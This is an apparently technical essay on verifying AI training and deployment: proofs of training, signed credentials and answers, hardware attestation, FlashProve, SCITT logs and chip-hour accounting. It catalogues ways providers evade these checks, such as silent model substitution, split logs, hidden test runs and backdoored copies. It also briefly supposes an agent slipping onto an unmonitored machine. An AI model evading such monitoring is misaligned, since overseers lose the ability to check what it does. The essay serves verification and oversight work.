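The estimate for the frontier proposal assumes that each processor can handle a million equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. Even with sampling inside the step, a full-step proof would cost about $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. Without that sampling, the equations for one step would occupy the 1,024 processors for about 174 years. The claimed overhead of less than 10% is for a design that leaves most of the training unproved, so it doesn't show that complete proofs have become millions of times cheaper than the earlier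 estimate.

Complete proofs are already affordable in some cases for smaller models. Balan and colleagues put the cost of a ZKAudit audit between $108 for a copyright check and $8,456 for a test of how different data would have changed the model.

### Carrying a proof in a credential

A proof file doesn't name the developer or give a date, so it's useful to attach it to a W3C credential. Balan and colleagues found no general standard for distributing zero-knowledge proofs, but the W3C format can refer to any file by its hash. Part of a credential for a fine-tuned model might look like this, with invented values:

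```
"credentialSubject": {
  "id": "urn:example:model-b",
  "baseModelHash": "poseidon:08ee...",
  "datasetRoot": "poseidon:41ab...",
  "manifestHash": "poseidon:c7d0...",
  "weightsHash": "poseidon:5d92...",
  "circuitHash": "sha256:77f1..."
},
"relatedResource": [{
  "id": "urn:example:training-proof-b",
  "digestSRI": "sha384-k3Vb..."
}]
```

The credential's `proof` field still contains an ordinary signature, and the training proof is the separate file under `relatedResource`. A verifier checks the signature, fetches the file, confirms its hash, and runs the proof checker with the values listed in the credential. Even if the developer issues the credential about its own model, the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's claim about the computation. The verifier must also know that someone competent has examined the circuit, because a developer could write one that accepts any weights.

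The hashes in the example begin with `poseidon` because Poseidon is a hash function designed for use inside proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one round of hashing takes about 75 equations with Poseidon and 7,500 with SHA-256. Model-signing tools generally use SHA-256, so the proof and the signed download may contain different hashes of the same weights. Someone with the file can recompute both hashes to check them, but someone who can only query the model needs evidence that both come from the same weights.

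If a developer wants to keep the circuit secret, an auditor can check the proof and issue a credential that states the result. Customers then have to trust the auditor again. Either kind of issuer can revoke the credential if someone finds a mistake in the circuit.

### What the committed data contains

The dataset root fixes the bytes and labels of every example. In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the quota for medical data counts examples with a medical label. If the contractor's 40,000 patient letters were labeled "general", a developer could train on all of them and still produce a sound proof that it had used no more than 600 examples with a medical label.

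Licences work the same way. The circuit can confirm that every example has a permitted licence code, but a person or program chose that code and may have copied it from a website that had no right to grant the licence. Even if the code is correct, a court might find the use unlawful. Akgül and colleagues write that policy violations become "cryptographically impossible to hide", but this is true only of violations that show up in the labels. The proof also cannot detect factual errors, because a model trained on wrong answers satisfies the same equations as one trained on right ones.

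The description can be incomplete even when every label is correct. A manifest that lists the source as "web crawl" may omit how the developer chose the websites or whether their owners objected, and the circuit doesn't check information that has no field in the manifest.

Developers can support a proof with some outside evidence. Balan and colleagues describe a proposal by Garg and others in which the prover must know a valid signature for each input. A hospital could sign the records it had permission to share, and the developer could prove that it used only signed records without revealing them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a sample of the dataset inside the proof, to show that it flags less than a stated share of the sample. The verifier would depend on the hospital's consent procedures in the first case, and on how often the classifier misses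 what it should flag in the second.

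## Attesting a deployed model's outputs

A training credential describes a file of weights, but most people who use a large model never receive that file. They send a question to a service and get text back. If a different model generated the text, the credential doesn't apply to that text.

A provider can change models without announcing it. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, describes services quietly switching to a compressed version or, when traffic is heavy, to one that handles less text at a time. Unannounced changes are a problem for auditors as well as customers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting on verifying AI development, points out that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model modified after testing.

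### One request through a signed lifecycle

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer. Suppose a pharmacist asks a hosted model whether two medicines are safe together. By the time the answer arrives, the chain contains up to five records:

1. **Corpus:** the developer hashes every training document and signs the Merkle root, along with the number of documents and statements about licences and screening for poisoned data.
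2. **Weights:** the developer hashes each layer of the model, signs the root of those hashes, and includes the hash of the corpus record.
3. **Quantization (optional):** whoever compresses the model signs the hashes of each layer before and after, the size of the rounding errors, and a hash of the program that did the rounding.
4. **Deployment:** the provider generates a key pair for one running copy of the model and signs a record tying the public key to the hash of the deployed weights.
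5. **Answer:** the server signs the answer with that copy's private key.

The server's signature covers a short list of values. For the pharmacist's question it might be this, with invented hashes:

```
{
  "output_hash": "e0b7...",
  "request_hash": "46fd...",
  "model_id": "model-a",
  "model_version": "2026.03",
  "weight_hash": "9f2c...",
  "deployment_id": "site-b-001",
  "key_id": "model-a-001",
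  "timestamp": 1790000000,
  "nonce": "5c1e...",
  "sequence_number": 847293
}
```

The pharmacist's software fetches the public key from the provider's website, rebuilds this list and checks the signature. It also confirms that the timestamp is less than 300 seconds old and that it hasn't received the nonce (a value used only once) before, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as new. The request hash ties the answer to the question. Sharif's procedure makes it optional to compare the weights hash with a known version of the model, but the pharmacist learns little about the model without that comparison. If the answer appears word by word, the signature comes at the end, and the pharmacist may have read the answer by then.

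An auditor can trace the signed answer back to the deployment record, then to the weights and the corpus, checking each signature and hash.

Sharif's design isn't detailed enough for two companies to build compatible software from it. The signature covers the model version and the deployment identifier, but the web headers that accompany an answer contain neither. The draft also doesn't define a canonical form for the list of signed fields, so verification would fail if two programs ordered the fields differently.

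Old answers are also harder to check. The provider replaces the signing key at least once a month and should keep the old public key on its website for another 30 days. After that, the key remains only in the provider's archive. A patient who disputes the answer a year later would need the provider's help to check it, unless the pharmacist had saved the public key.

Sharif submitted the Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as an individual on 31 March 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one is not an adopted standard. Its "Standards Track" label indicates the status Sharif intends for it. This version was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

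### What the operator's signature leaves open

Suppose the service is busy that evening, and the provider sends the pharmacist's question to a model a tenth of the size. The signing program takes the weights hash from a settings file that still lists the large model, so it signs `9f2c...`. The pharmacist's software accepts the signature, and an auditor could follow the chain back to a corpus that the small model was not trained on.

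Sharif lists silent substitution by the provider among the threats, but the signature can't prevent it here because the provider controls both the server and the key. The signature stops anyone else from altering the answer on its way to the pharmacist. It also makes the provider's claim hard to deny later, so if an employee leaks the server logs, the signed answer proves that the provider made a false statement.

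The deployment record has a field for a hardware report, which could supply the missing evidence. However, none of the nine steps in Sharif's full-chain check examines that report.

### Hardware evidence and TRACE

A hardware report can tie the signing key to the program that runs the model. Duddu and colleagues suggested a scheme for Laminator that would work here. The program generates the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware attests the key once. If the approved program also hashes the weights it loads and signs only answers produced with those weights, the provider can't use the key to sign a smaller model's answers.

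Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is a format for records of this kind, aimed at AI agents (models that carry out tasks using other software). OPAQUE, a company that sells TEE-based services, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to Infosecurity Magazine, TRACE combines three existing pieces of work:

| Component | Its job in TRACE | In the pharmacist's case |
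|---|---|---|
| EAT (RFC 9711) | Format for the signed claims | The record that comes with the answer |
| RATS (RFC 9334) | Roles of attester, verifier and relying party | The server, a service that checks its report, and the pharmacist |
| SCITT (a draft) | Anchoring in a public log | A dated entry that the provider can't quietly replace |

The record links the runtime environment, the software that ran, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data, and the tools the agent used. It covers more than Sharif's answer record. A hospital could use it to check whether an agent with access to patient files was also allowed to send email. But the record identifies the model only if the software also reports a hash of the weights.

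A TRACE record can cover only what the attested software observes, so if an agent gets onto another machine, its actions there will be missing. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore goes too far when he says that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." As with other TEE evidence, the verifier also has to trust the chip makers, two of which, AMD and Intel, support the format.

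The Linux Foundation announced on 25 August 2026 that it would govern the specification. The reference library had received nearly 135,000 downloads in about ten weeks, but download counts usually include automated systems and don't show how many services issue TRACE records.

Model size is another obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current TEEs as generally unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

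### Sampled checks

A provider can also offer evidence without special hardware. As a model computes an answer, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The provider can commit to all these numbers by publishing a Merkle root before it knows which ones a checker will ask for. The checker then picks random paths from the output back to the question, and the provider reveals only the numbers along those paths. If those numbers are inconsistent with the declared model, the answer wasn't computed as claimed.

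Preparing this evidence takes milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof for a similar model may take minutes. Researchers tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It detected every attempt they made to cheat, whether they searched for intermediate numbers that would lead to a chosen answer, worked backwards from that answer, or swapped the model's final scores.

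The method assumes that models that behave differently also produce different numbers along most paths. This is plausible if the provider substitutes a much smaller model, but less obvious for a copy with a backdoor, which may produce nearly the same numbers as the original on ordinary questions. The published tests cover only specific attacks, whereas a full proof is sound against every attack within the prover's computing power.

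In another version, two providers run the same model and a referee steps in if their answers differ. The referee asks each provider for its intermediate result from the halfway point of the computation. If these results match, the error must be in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first. By repeating this on the half with the error, the referee can find the first disputed step out of a million in about 20 rounds and recompute only that step. The pharmacist then has to trust only that at least one provider is honest.

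An auditor can also sample whole requests. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *IMMACULATE* cryptographically checking a small share of a service's requests to detect whether the provider has substituted a model, compressed it too far, or billed for too many tokens. They report that the checks lowered the service's throughput by less than 1%.

As with replayed training steps, the chance of catching a provider depends on how often it cheats. Suppose an auditor checks a share $f$ of requests, the provider uses the wrong model for a share $s$, and every check of a wrong answer exposes it. After $n$ requests, the chance of at least one detection is

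$$1 - (1 - fs)^n$$

If the auditor checks one request in 1,000 and the provider cheats on one in ten, the chance of catching it reaches 95% after about 30,000 requests, which a busy service may handle in minutes. If the provider cheats only on the pharmacist's question, the chance is 0.1%. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cheats to cut costs, since it has to cheat often to save much, but it offers little protection against an attacker who wants to change one important answer.

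### Full proofs of each answer

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first efficient system for producing a zero-knowledge proof that covers every token of a language model's reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a proof that followed this process would grow very quickly with the length of the text. DeepProve instead starts with the finished reply and proves that it is the correct output for the prompt.

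It proved about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent family of small models from Google. A 300-token answer from Gemma 3 would take about three and a half minutes to prove. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens per minute by dividing the work among several machines.

Other developers have reported much higher speeds for larger models. Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026, claims between 53 and 77 tokens per second but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results, and that Attestable's system is limited to 16,000 tokens and uses whole-number arithmetic for the largest calculations.

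### FlashProve

The AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving answers from large models, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare also worked on FlashProve.

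#### What the user checks

The pharmacist's question would go through these steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, often called the model's fingerprint. It takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. The pharmacist downloads the fingerprint, which is 6.5 MB, and sends the question.
3. The provider returns the answer and then generates the proof, which is about 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens.
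4. The pharmacist's computer runs a verifier on the fingerprint, the question, the answer and the proof. This takes 17 seconds using 24 processor threads or 21 seconds using one, and needs no graphics processor.

If the check passes, the answer matches what the committed model produces for that question. The pharmacist doesn't have to trust the provider about which weights it ran, and the weights stay secret. The answer may still be medically wrong, since the proof only shows which model produced it.

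Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that an altered answer can reach the user before anyone detects the problem, because the proof comes after the answer. A pharmacist who needs protection from this would have to wait for the proof before acting.

The verifier also needs the exact text that went into the model. Many services add their own instructions to a user's question and keep them private. Such a service would have to disclose the instructions or extend the proof to cover text that the user can't see.

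#### Speed and components

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 graphics processor proved about 110 tokens per second. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

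Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with ordinary software. A provider that proved every request would need dozens of times as much hardware, but one that proved one request in 1,000 would need only about 7% to 10% more. Proving a sample of requests would combine well with random audits like those of Guo and colleagues.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the public code has three programs:

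- **The prover** generates the proofs. It needs one 80 GB graphics processor and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.
- **The fast verifier**, written in C++, is for everyday use.
- **The reference verifier** is slower. The team wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the protocol's soundness theorem.

The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the fast one. The protocol exists in three forms (the paper, the Lean version and the running code), and Anthropic doesn't promise that they all match, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare the three forms. The prover hasn't been formally verified. A mistake in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights.

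#### Limits and deployment

The fingerprint in Anthropic's tests belongs to a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and whole-number arithmetic. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and often choose tokens partly at random. FlashProve's strict check requires every token in a reply to be the model's highest-scoring one. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software met this requirement.

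An honest provider would therefore fail the strict check if it added FlashProve to an existing service without changing how the model generates text. It could instead serve customers the whole-number version's answers. Or it could use a looser rule that tolerates some lower-scoring tokens, but then an attacker could change some tokens without detection.

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for many real conversations, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae adds that someone might learn something about the weights by timing the proofs, a risk that Anthropic left for later work.

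Nobody appears to be using FlashProve in a public service. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says there are no current plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory. Ticong notes that the code repository is labeled an unmaintained research artifact.

### From an answer to a training credential

Even with a valid proof, the pharmacist knows only that the answer came from the model with a certain fingerprint. The training credential lists an ordinary SHA-256 hash, `9f2c...`, of the original weights. Several links have to hold before the credential says anything about the answer:

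| Link | Evidence | What the pharmacist must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to fingerprint | A proof from a system like FlashProve | The cryptography and the verifier's code |
| Fingerprint to compressed weights | A signed statement from someone who computed both the fingerprint and the file's hash | That signer's honesty and competence |
| Compressed weights to original weights | A quantization record | Whoever signed it, unless someone repeats the rounding |
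| Original weights to credential | The same SHA-256 hash in both | The hash function and the issuer's control of its key |
| Credential to training run | Replay, a hardware report or a proof of training | The assumptions behind that evidence, or the issuer's word if there is none |

Hardware evidence replaces the proof in the first row with a report and a signature. The approved program can report the SHA-256 hash of the file it loads, so the second row is no longer needed. But the pharmacist has to trust the chip maker, whoever approved the program, and whoever guards the machine. With a sampled check, the first row holds only with some probability.

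The middle rows are easy to overlook. A third party published the 4-bit version of Meta's Maverick that Anthropic used. A proof about that version leads back only to the third party's file, so someone still has to show that the file came from Meta's weights. If both sets of weights are public, anyone with the build details can check this by repeating the rounding. For a secret model, an auditor could do this privately and sign a credential containing the fingerprint and both hashes.

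That credential should also name the model, because a fingerprint doesn't include the model's name. A provider could publish the small model's fingerprint under the large model's name, and every proof would pass. The provider could also give an auditor one fingerprint and customers another. A public register with one current entry per model version would prevent this if the auditor and the pharmacist both took the fingerprint from it.

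## False statements, missing steps and undeclared runs

A provider that gives an auditor one fingerprint and its customers another can produce valid proofs for both. Neither proof fails, because neither covers the existence of the other fingerprint. A verifier therefore has to keep four properties of a training record apart:

1. Nobody has changed the record since its author signed it.
2. Its statements are true.
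3. It contains every relevant event.
4. The resulting model behaves acceptably.

An unaltered credential can still contain a false statement, as the data contractor's did when it made a false promise about medical records. A record can also be true but incomplete, as when a lab reports that its model passed a test for dangerous chemistry advice on 4 May but omits the failures on 2 and 3 May. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that the model behaves well. A lab may record everything, including the runs that crashed, and still release a model that recommends a withdrawn drug because the medical textbooks in its data are twenty years old. Conversely, a model with a forged record may behave well.

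The difference between truth and completeness is easy to write down. Let $E$ be the set of relevant events that took place, and $R$ the set of events in the record. Then

$$\text{truth: } R \subseteq E, \qquad \text{completeness: } E \subseteq R$$

A verifier receives only $R$. Signatures and hashes make later changes to $R$ detectable, and hardware reports, replay and zero-knowledge proofs can test its entries, but the verifier cannot recover $E$ from $R$ alone. Judging whether $R$ is complete requires outside information, such as a promise the lab made before the run, another organisation's records, or a visit to the data centre. Someone also has to decide which events are relevant, since few people would want a credential for every five-minute trial on one accelerator.

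### Transparency services

A log that the developer doesn't run at least gives all verifiers the same $R$. The IETF has a general design for such logs, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). It generalises Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare the procedure to having a document notarised:

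1. An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a bill of materials for a model. The signed part includes an identifier for the issuer and one for the product, called the subject.
2. The issuer sends the statement to a transparency service, which maintains the log.
3. The service checks the signature and any other conditions in its registration policy. The policy itself has to be in the log too.
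4. The service adds the statement and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log.
5. A customer checks the statement and the receipt, without having to contact the service.

The service must keep every entry in its original order, show everyone with access the same sequence, and preserve enough information for auditors to repeat its checks. It doesn't need to interpret the statements, and issuers may encrypt them.

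The IETF published the SCITT architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026, along with RFC 9942, which defines the receipts. RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard, the first of the two levels on the IETF's standards track, so the architecture is no longer a draft, although coverage of TRACE listed it as one. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which specifies the requests and error messages for a transparency service's web interface, was still a working-group draft in May 2026.

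A receipt proves that an issuer made a statement. The IETF standard acknowledges that the statement may be false and that issuers may register some statements and withhold others. Its remedy for withholding is that customers should reject any signed statement for which they can't find a receipt from a service they trust. This gives a lab a reason to register documents it wants people to accept, but not documents it wants to hide, such as the results of a failed safety test.

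### Two records for two audiences

With anchoring alone, a lab can still show its customers and a regulator conflicting credentials for the same model. If both audiences require receipts, both credentials have to be in a log, and anyone who searches that log for the model's subject identifier will find both.

The lab can avoid this by registering the credentials under two different identifiers. Requiring the identifier to be the hash of the weights would help, but a lab could change one weight slightly and get a new hash for a model that behaves the same. The regulator therefore also needs to obtain the model the way a customer does and compare hashes.

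The log's operator could also cheat by showing the regulator one version of the log and the customers another, which is known in SCITT as equivocation. The best remedy is for several parties to compare the roots they have received. Two different roots for a log of the same length, both signed by the service, prove that the service has misbehaved.

If the two logs have different lengths, the comparison needs a consistency proof. Say the log had four entries last week, with the root $h_{1234}$, and has six today. The two new entries have a combined hash $h_{56}$, and today's root should be

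$$H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{56})$$

The service sends $h_{56}$, and the auditor joins it to last week's root, hashes the result and compares it with today's root. If the operator has since removed entry 3, the two hashes won't match. The IETF standard requires every service to support proofs that an entry is in the log. Consistency proofs are optional, so a regulator choosing a service should ask for them.

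If a customer and a regulator get roots only from the service and never compare them, the service could show them different logs for years without either noticing. Publishing every root somewhere that neither the lab nor the service controls removes the need to exchange roots directly, provided both parties check there. Registering the credential with several independent services also helps, because the lab would then need all of them to collude. But none of these measures reveals an event that the lab never registered, because it would be missing from every version of every log.

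### Numbered events

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, also aims to make missing entries detectable, noting that an auditor looking at an ordinary log can't tell a month with little activity from one whose events somebody deleted. The framework comes from the VeritasChain Standards Organization and uses SCITT for its logs.

The document has little formal standing. Kamimura submitted it to the IETF as an individual, first in January 2026 and then in a revised version dated 21 July, which expires on 22 January 2027. No working group has adopted it, and its intended status is "Informational", so publication would not make it a standard. It is also about the decisions of AI systems in use, such as trades and diagnoses, and explicitly leaves out the provenance of training data. But training also consists of events in a sequence, so a lab could apply the same mechanism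 to it:

1. A logger gives each event the next number and includes the hash of the previous event.
2. At regular intervals, it computes a Merkle root for the events so far.
3. It publishes the root in an outside system, such as a public ledger or a timestamping service.
4. An auditor checks the numbers for gaps, asks for proofs that particular events are under the root, and asks for a consistency proof between each root and the next.

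In an August draft for a related specification, Kamimura (2026) also requires verifiers to compare the size of the tree with a sealed count of events. The root doesn't always determine the number of events, because some programs fill up an incomplete tree by repeating the last entry. A list of three events can then have the same root as a list of four in which the fourth repeats the third.

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, adds a further check for services that refuse harmful requests. The motive was an incident in January 2026 in which, by Kamimura's account, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that its moderation was working. Outsiders couldn't verify whether the system had refused anything. Under the proposal, the system must log each request as an attempt before any safety check begins, and each attempt must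 later get exactly one outcome:

$$\text{attempts} = \text{refusals} + \text{generated outputs} + \text{errors}$$

With 1,000 attempts, 60 refusals, 930 outputs and 8 errors, two requests have no recorded outcome, and the provider has to explain why. They may still be in progress, or somebody may have left out their results.

### Events the logger never receives

A lab that wants to hide a failed test has several options, and these mechanisms catch only some of them.

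| What the lab does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Deletes event 17 after the root is public | The gap between 16 and 18, and the published root |
| Deletes event 17 and renumbers the rest | The published root and the event count |
| Logs the start of a test but not the result | An attempt with no outcome |
| Deletes a test and its result before publishing the next root, then renumbers | Nothing, unless someone outside already has a receipt or a copy |
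| Runs the test on a machine that isn't connected to the logger | Nothing in the log |

In the fourth row, the equation still balances because removing one attempt together with its output lowers both sides from 1,000 to 999. Kamimura points this out and notes that detecting the removal requires a commitment to the whole set of events. The commitment protects only the events it covers, so with one root a day, a lab that controls the logger can change or delete that day's events until midnight. Sending each event to an outside transparency service immediately, and getting a receipt for it, leaves the lab much less time to do so.

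The last row matters most for training. The logger assigns number 18 to the next event it receives, so an event that never arrives leaves no gap in the numbering. VAP can therefore detect events removed from the log, but not events that never reached it. Kamimura concedes this in the refusal proposal. The proposal's October 2026 revision no longer claims that early logging "prevents" selective logging, and instead describes what early logging makes detectable.

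The related *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the same kind of equation guarantees there is no selective logging. That is true only if nothing can happen without going through the logger. A lab could get closer to this by building the logger into attested software on every machine, but it would still have to show that it has no other machines.

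European law lets people demand the deletion of personal data, which is hard to reconcile with a log that never deletes anything. Kamimura suggests logging only a hash of sensitive material, or encrypting the material and destroying the key when the material must be deleted. The log then still shows that the event took place, but nobody can read its contents. A lab could cite privacy to justify destroying an embarrassing test report, so an independent party should hold a copy of the key or at least approve its destruction.

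### Undeclared data

Committing to a dataset before the run doesn't stop a lab from training on other files as well, and replay will usually miss a few extra batches. The best remedy is a second record of data access to check against the first. An Internet-Draft on evidence for data access, submitted to the IETF, argues for a gateway that issues a receipt each time someone reads from a database. A program that bypasses the gateway gets no receipt and leaves no sign in the chain of receipts, so the second record has to come from the database itself.

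For training data, the equivalent is an independent custodian. Suppose a national library keeps its own signed list of the 12 million scanned pages it has sent to a lab. If the lab's record accounts for 11.4 million, someone should ask about the other 600,000. The lab may have discarded them as duplicates or used them in an undeclared run.

The custodian knows only about its own deliveries, so the method doesn't help with a pirated copy of the same books or with web pages that the lab collected itself. The custodian also can't tell how many models the lab trained on the pages it delivered.

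### A starting model with an unknown history

A fine-tuned model needs a credential for its starting model, another for the model before that, and so on back to random weights that a verifier can regenerate. The lab should commit to the hash of the starting weights before the run, so that it can't later claim to have started from a more acceptable model.

Many chains will end early, because most existing open models have no such record and nobody can now create a credible one. Their entry should be "history unknown", so that the verifier can decide whether that is acceptable. Even a model trained from random starting weights can be influenced by an undocumented model, if the lab used that model to generate training text. A complete history would need an entry for the generator too.

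### Discarded evaluations

Leaving out failed tests can make a poor model look safe even if every published result is true. If a model's answers vary and it passes a certain test 30% of the time, a lab that runs the test five times has an 83% chance of at least one pass:

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

The natural remedy is to register each test before it starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials. The lab logs the hash of the weights, the hash of the questions and the pass mark, and must then log a result. This adapts Kamimura's pairing of attempts with outcomes. However, the lab could rehearse the test on an unconnected machine and register it only once a pass looked likely.

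An outside evaluator can prevent rehearsal by keeping its questions secret and counting the attempts itself. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented methods for doing this that hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the lab. The same account describes outside evaluators as short of resources and often able to see little of how a model was developed. They would still miss the lab's internal tests, which may well be the most alarming ones, unless they had a right to inspect them.

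### A later fine-tuning run

A customer who downloads the model can detect later fine-tuning by comparing hashes. Changes are harder to detect when they are stored as LoRA corrections in a separate file, because the main weights file still matches the hash in the credential even though the model behaves differently. The record should therefore include a hash of every file that the serving program loads.

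With a hosted model, attested inference helps if the provider offers it. A verifier can also rerun a sample of logged questions on the registered weights and compare the answers. A prototype that Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented at the AViD workshop tolerates the usual rounding differences, and Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion on how to log a service's questions and answers securely for this purpose.

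Recomputation is good at exposing a different model or heavy fine-tuning, but much weaker against a backdoor, because the trigger will rarely appear in the sample. An inspector could look at the files on the servers instead, but would see them only as they were on the day of the visit. Neither method covers a fine-tuned copy that the lab keeps for its own staff.

### An account of chip-hours

Whatever else a lab leaves out, a large training run needs many accelerators for a long time. A verifier who knows how many the lab has can add up the hours in its credentials and see what is left over. With $N$ chips available for $T$ hours, and declared jobs that used $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ chip-hours, the unexplained amount is

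$$U = N T - \sum_i h_i$$

A hypothetical lab has 10,000 accelerators available for 800 hours (about 33 days), or 8 million chip-hours. Its credentials cover 6.4 million of them, which leaves 1.6 million, or 20%, unexplained.

The difference between 6.4 million and 8 million chip-hours could put a model over the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. If each chip manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for an H100, 6.4 million chip-hours come to about $9.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. If the lab spent all 8 million hours on the same model, the total would be about $1.15 \times 10^{25}$, which is over it.

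The gap is an upper limit on undeclared training with the counted chips, and a reason to ask the lab for records of its other work. It doesn't show that the lab did any undeclared training, because chips also sit idle, break down, process customers' queries and run experiments that fail. Small runs are hard to detect this way. A fine-tuning job of 800 chip-hours would be 0.01% of the total, too little to distinguish from time lost to repairs.

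The chip count matters most in the calculation. If the lab had declared only 8,000 of its accelerators, the verifier would have calculated 6.4 million available hours and found no gap, leaving the other 2,000 chips free for a secret run. Even an honest 5% error in $N$ shifts $U$ by 400,000 hours, a quarter of the gap. A lab could also overstate usage in its credentials by claiming that a declared run took 8 million hours when it took 6.4 million. Timing some replayed steps on the same hardware would expose an overstatement that large, but replay can't reveal chips at an undisclosed site.

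So the count of a lab's chips has to come from outside the lab, for instance from chip makers' sales records, electricity use or inspectors. Sales records don't show who has a chip after it is resold, and none of these sources alone would reveal accelerators that the lab rents abroad through another company.

Research on this is at an early stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about the amount of computation used in training as a direction for future work, while it treats proof of which model is running as achievable with current methods. Several of the ideas discussed at the workshop in May would still help with the account:

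- Sensors outside the machines could record power use and distinguish training from other work, without picking up trade secrets. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp described initial work on this.
- Zero-knowledge proofs could establish how much computation a declared run used. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are studying this.
- Memory checks could show that a chip isn't busy with something else. In the approach outlined by Mauricio Baker of RAND, a chip would answer challenges about the contents of its memory or prove that it had erased them.

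A memory check might let the lab show that some of the unexplained 20% was idle time. But all three ideas apply only to chips that the verifier already knows about, and the workshop account offers no method for finding hidden ones. According to the account, reports from trusted hardware inside an adversary's own data centre are probably not enough on their own against an attacker with a state's resources. Measurements from outside should be harder for such an attacker to manipulate.

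### When a signed lie is costly

Supporters of signed records can fairly reply to much of this that they don't claim to stop people lying. In the words of the IETF standard, "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." A lab that makes a false claim in a press release can later dispute what it meant or delete the page. If it signs and registers the claim, the exact wording stays available with a date and a signature. Signing also benefits honest issuers, because nobody can frame them for a statement they didn't make as long as they keep control of their keys.

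Whether this deters anyone depends on the odds. Suppose a lie is worth $G$ to the lab, the penalty is $L$, and the chance that somebody discovers and proves the lie is $q$. A lab that cares only about money will be deterred if

$$q L > G$$

If a lab saves \$30 million by using unlicensed books and lying about it, and would have to pay \$200 million if caught, the chance of being caught has to exceed 15% to make the lie unprofitable on average. A signature does little to help anyone discover the lie, but it makes the lie easier to prove afterwards. Discovery depends on things like employees who talk, court orders for internal documents, and random replay.

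There also has to be a penalty for false statements. The IETF leaves liability and damage to reputation outside the scope of SCITT, so these depend on contracts, courts and regulators. A well-known company with a large business to protect has more to lose than a shell company set up to sign one credential, which can close. A signer may also claim that someone stole its key, and the attacks on hardware keys make that claim more believable for reports signed by a chip.

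Vague claims weaken deterrence further. A lab that describes its data as "a web crawl" has said almost nothing that anyone could prove false. Omissions weaken it even more, because a lab that leaves out a run may not have signed anything false. A regulator could require labs to sign a statement of completeness, such as "Between 1 March and 3 April 2026, we had 10,000 accelerators, and they ran only the jobs listed here." If an employee later produced the logs of another job, the lab would have to defend a false statement rather than an omission. If a lab refused to sign, the regulator could treat that as a reason to send inspectors.
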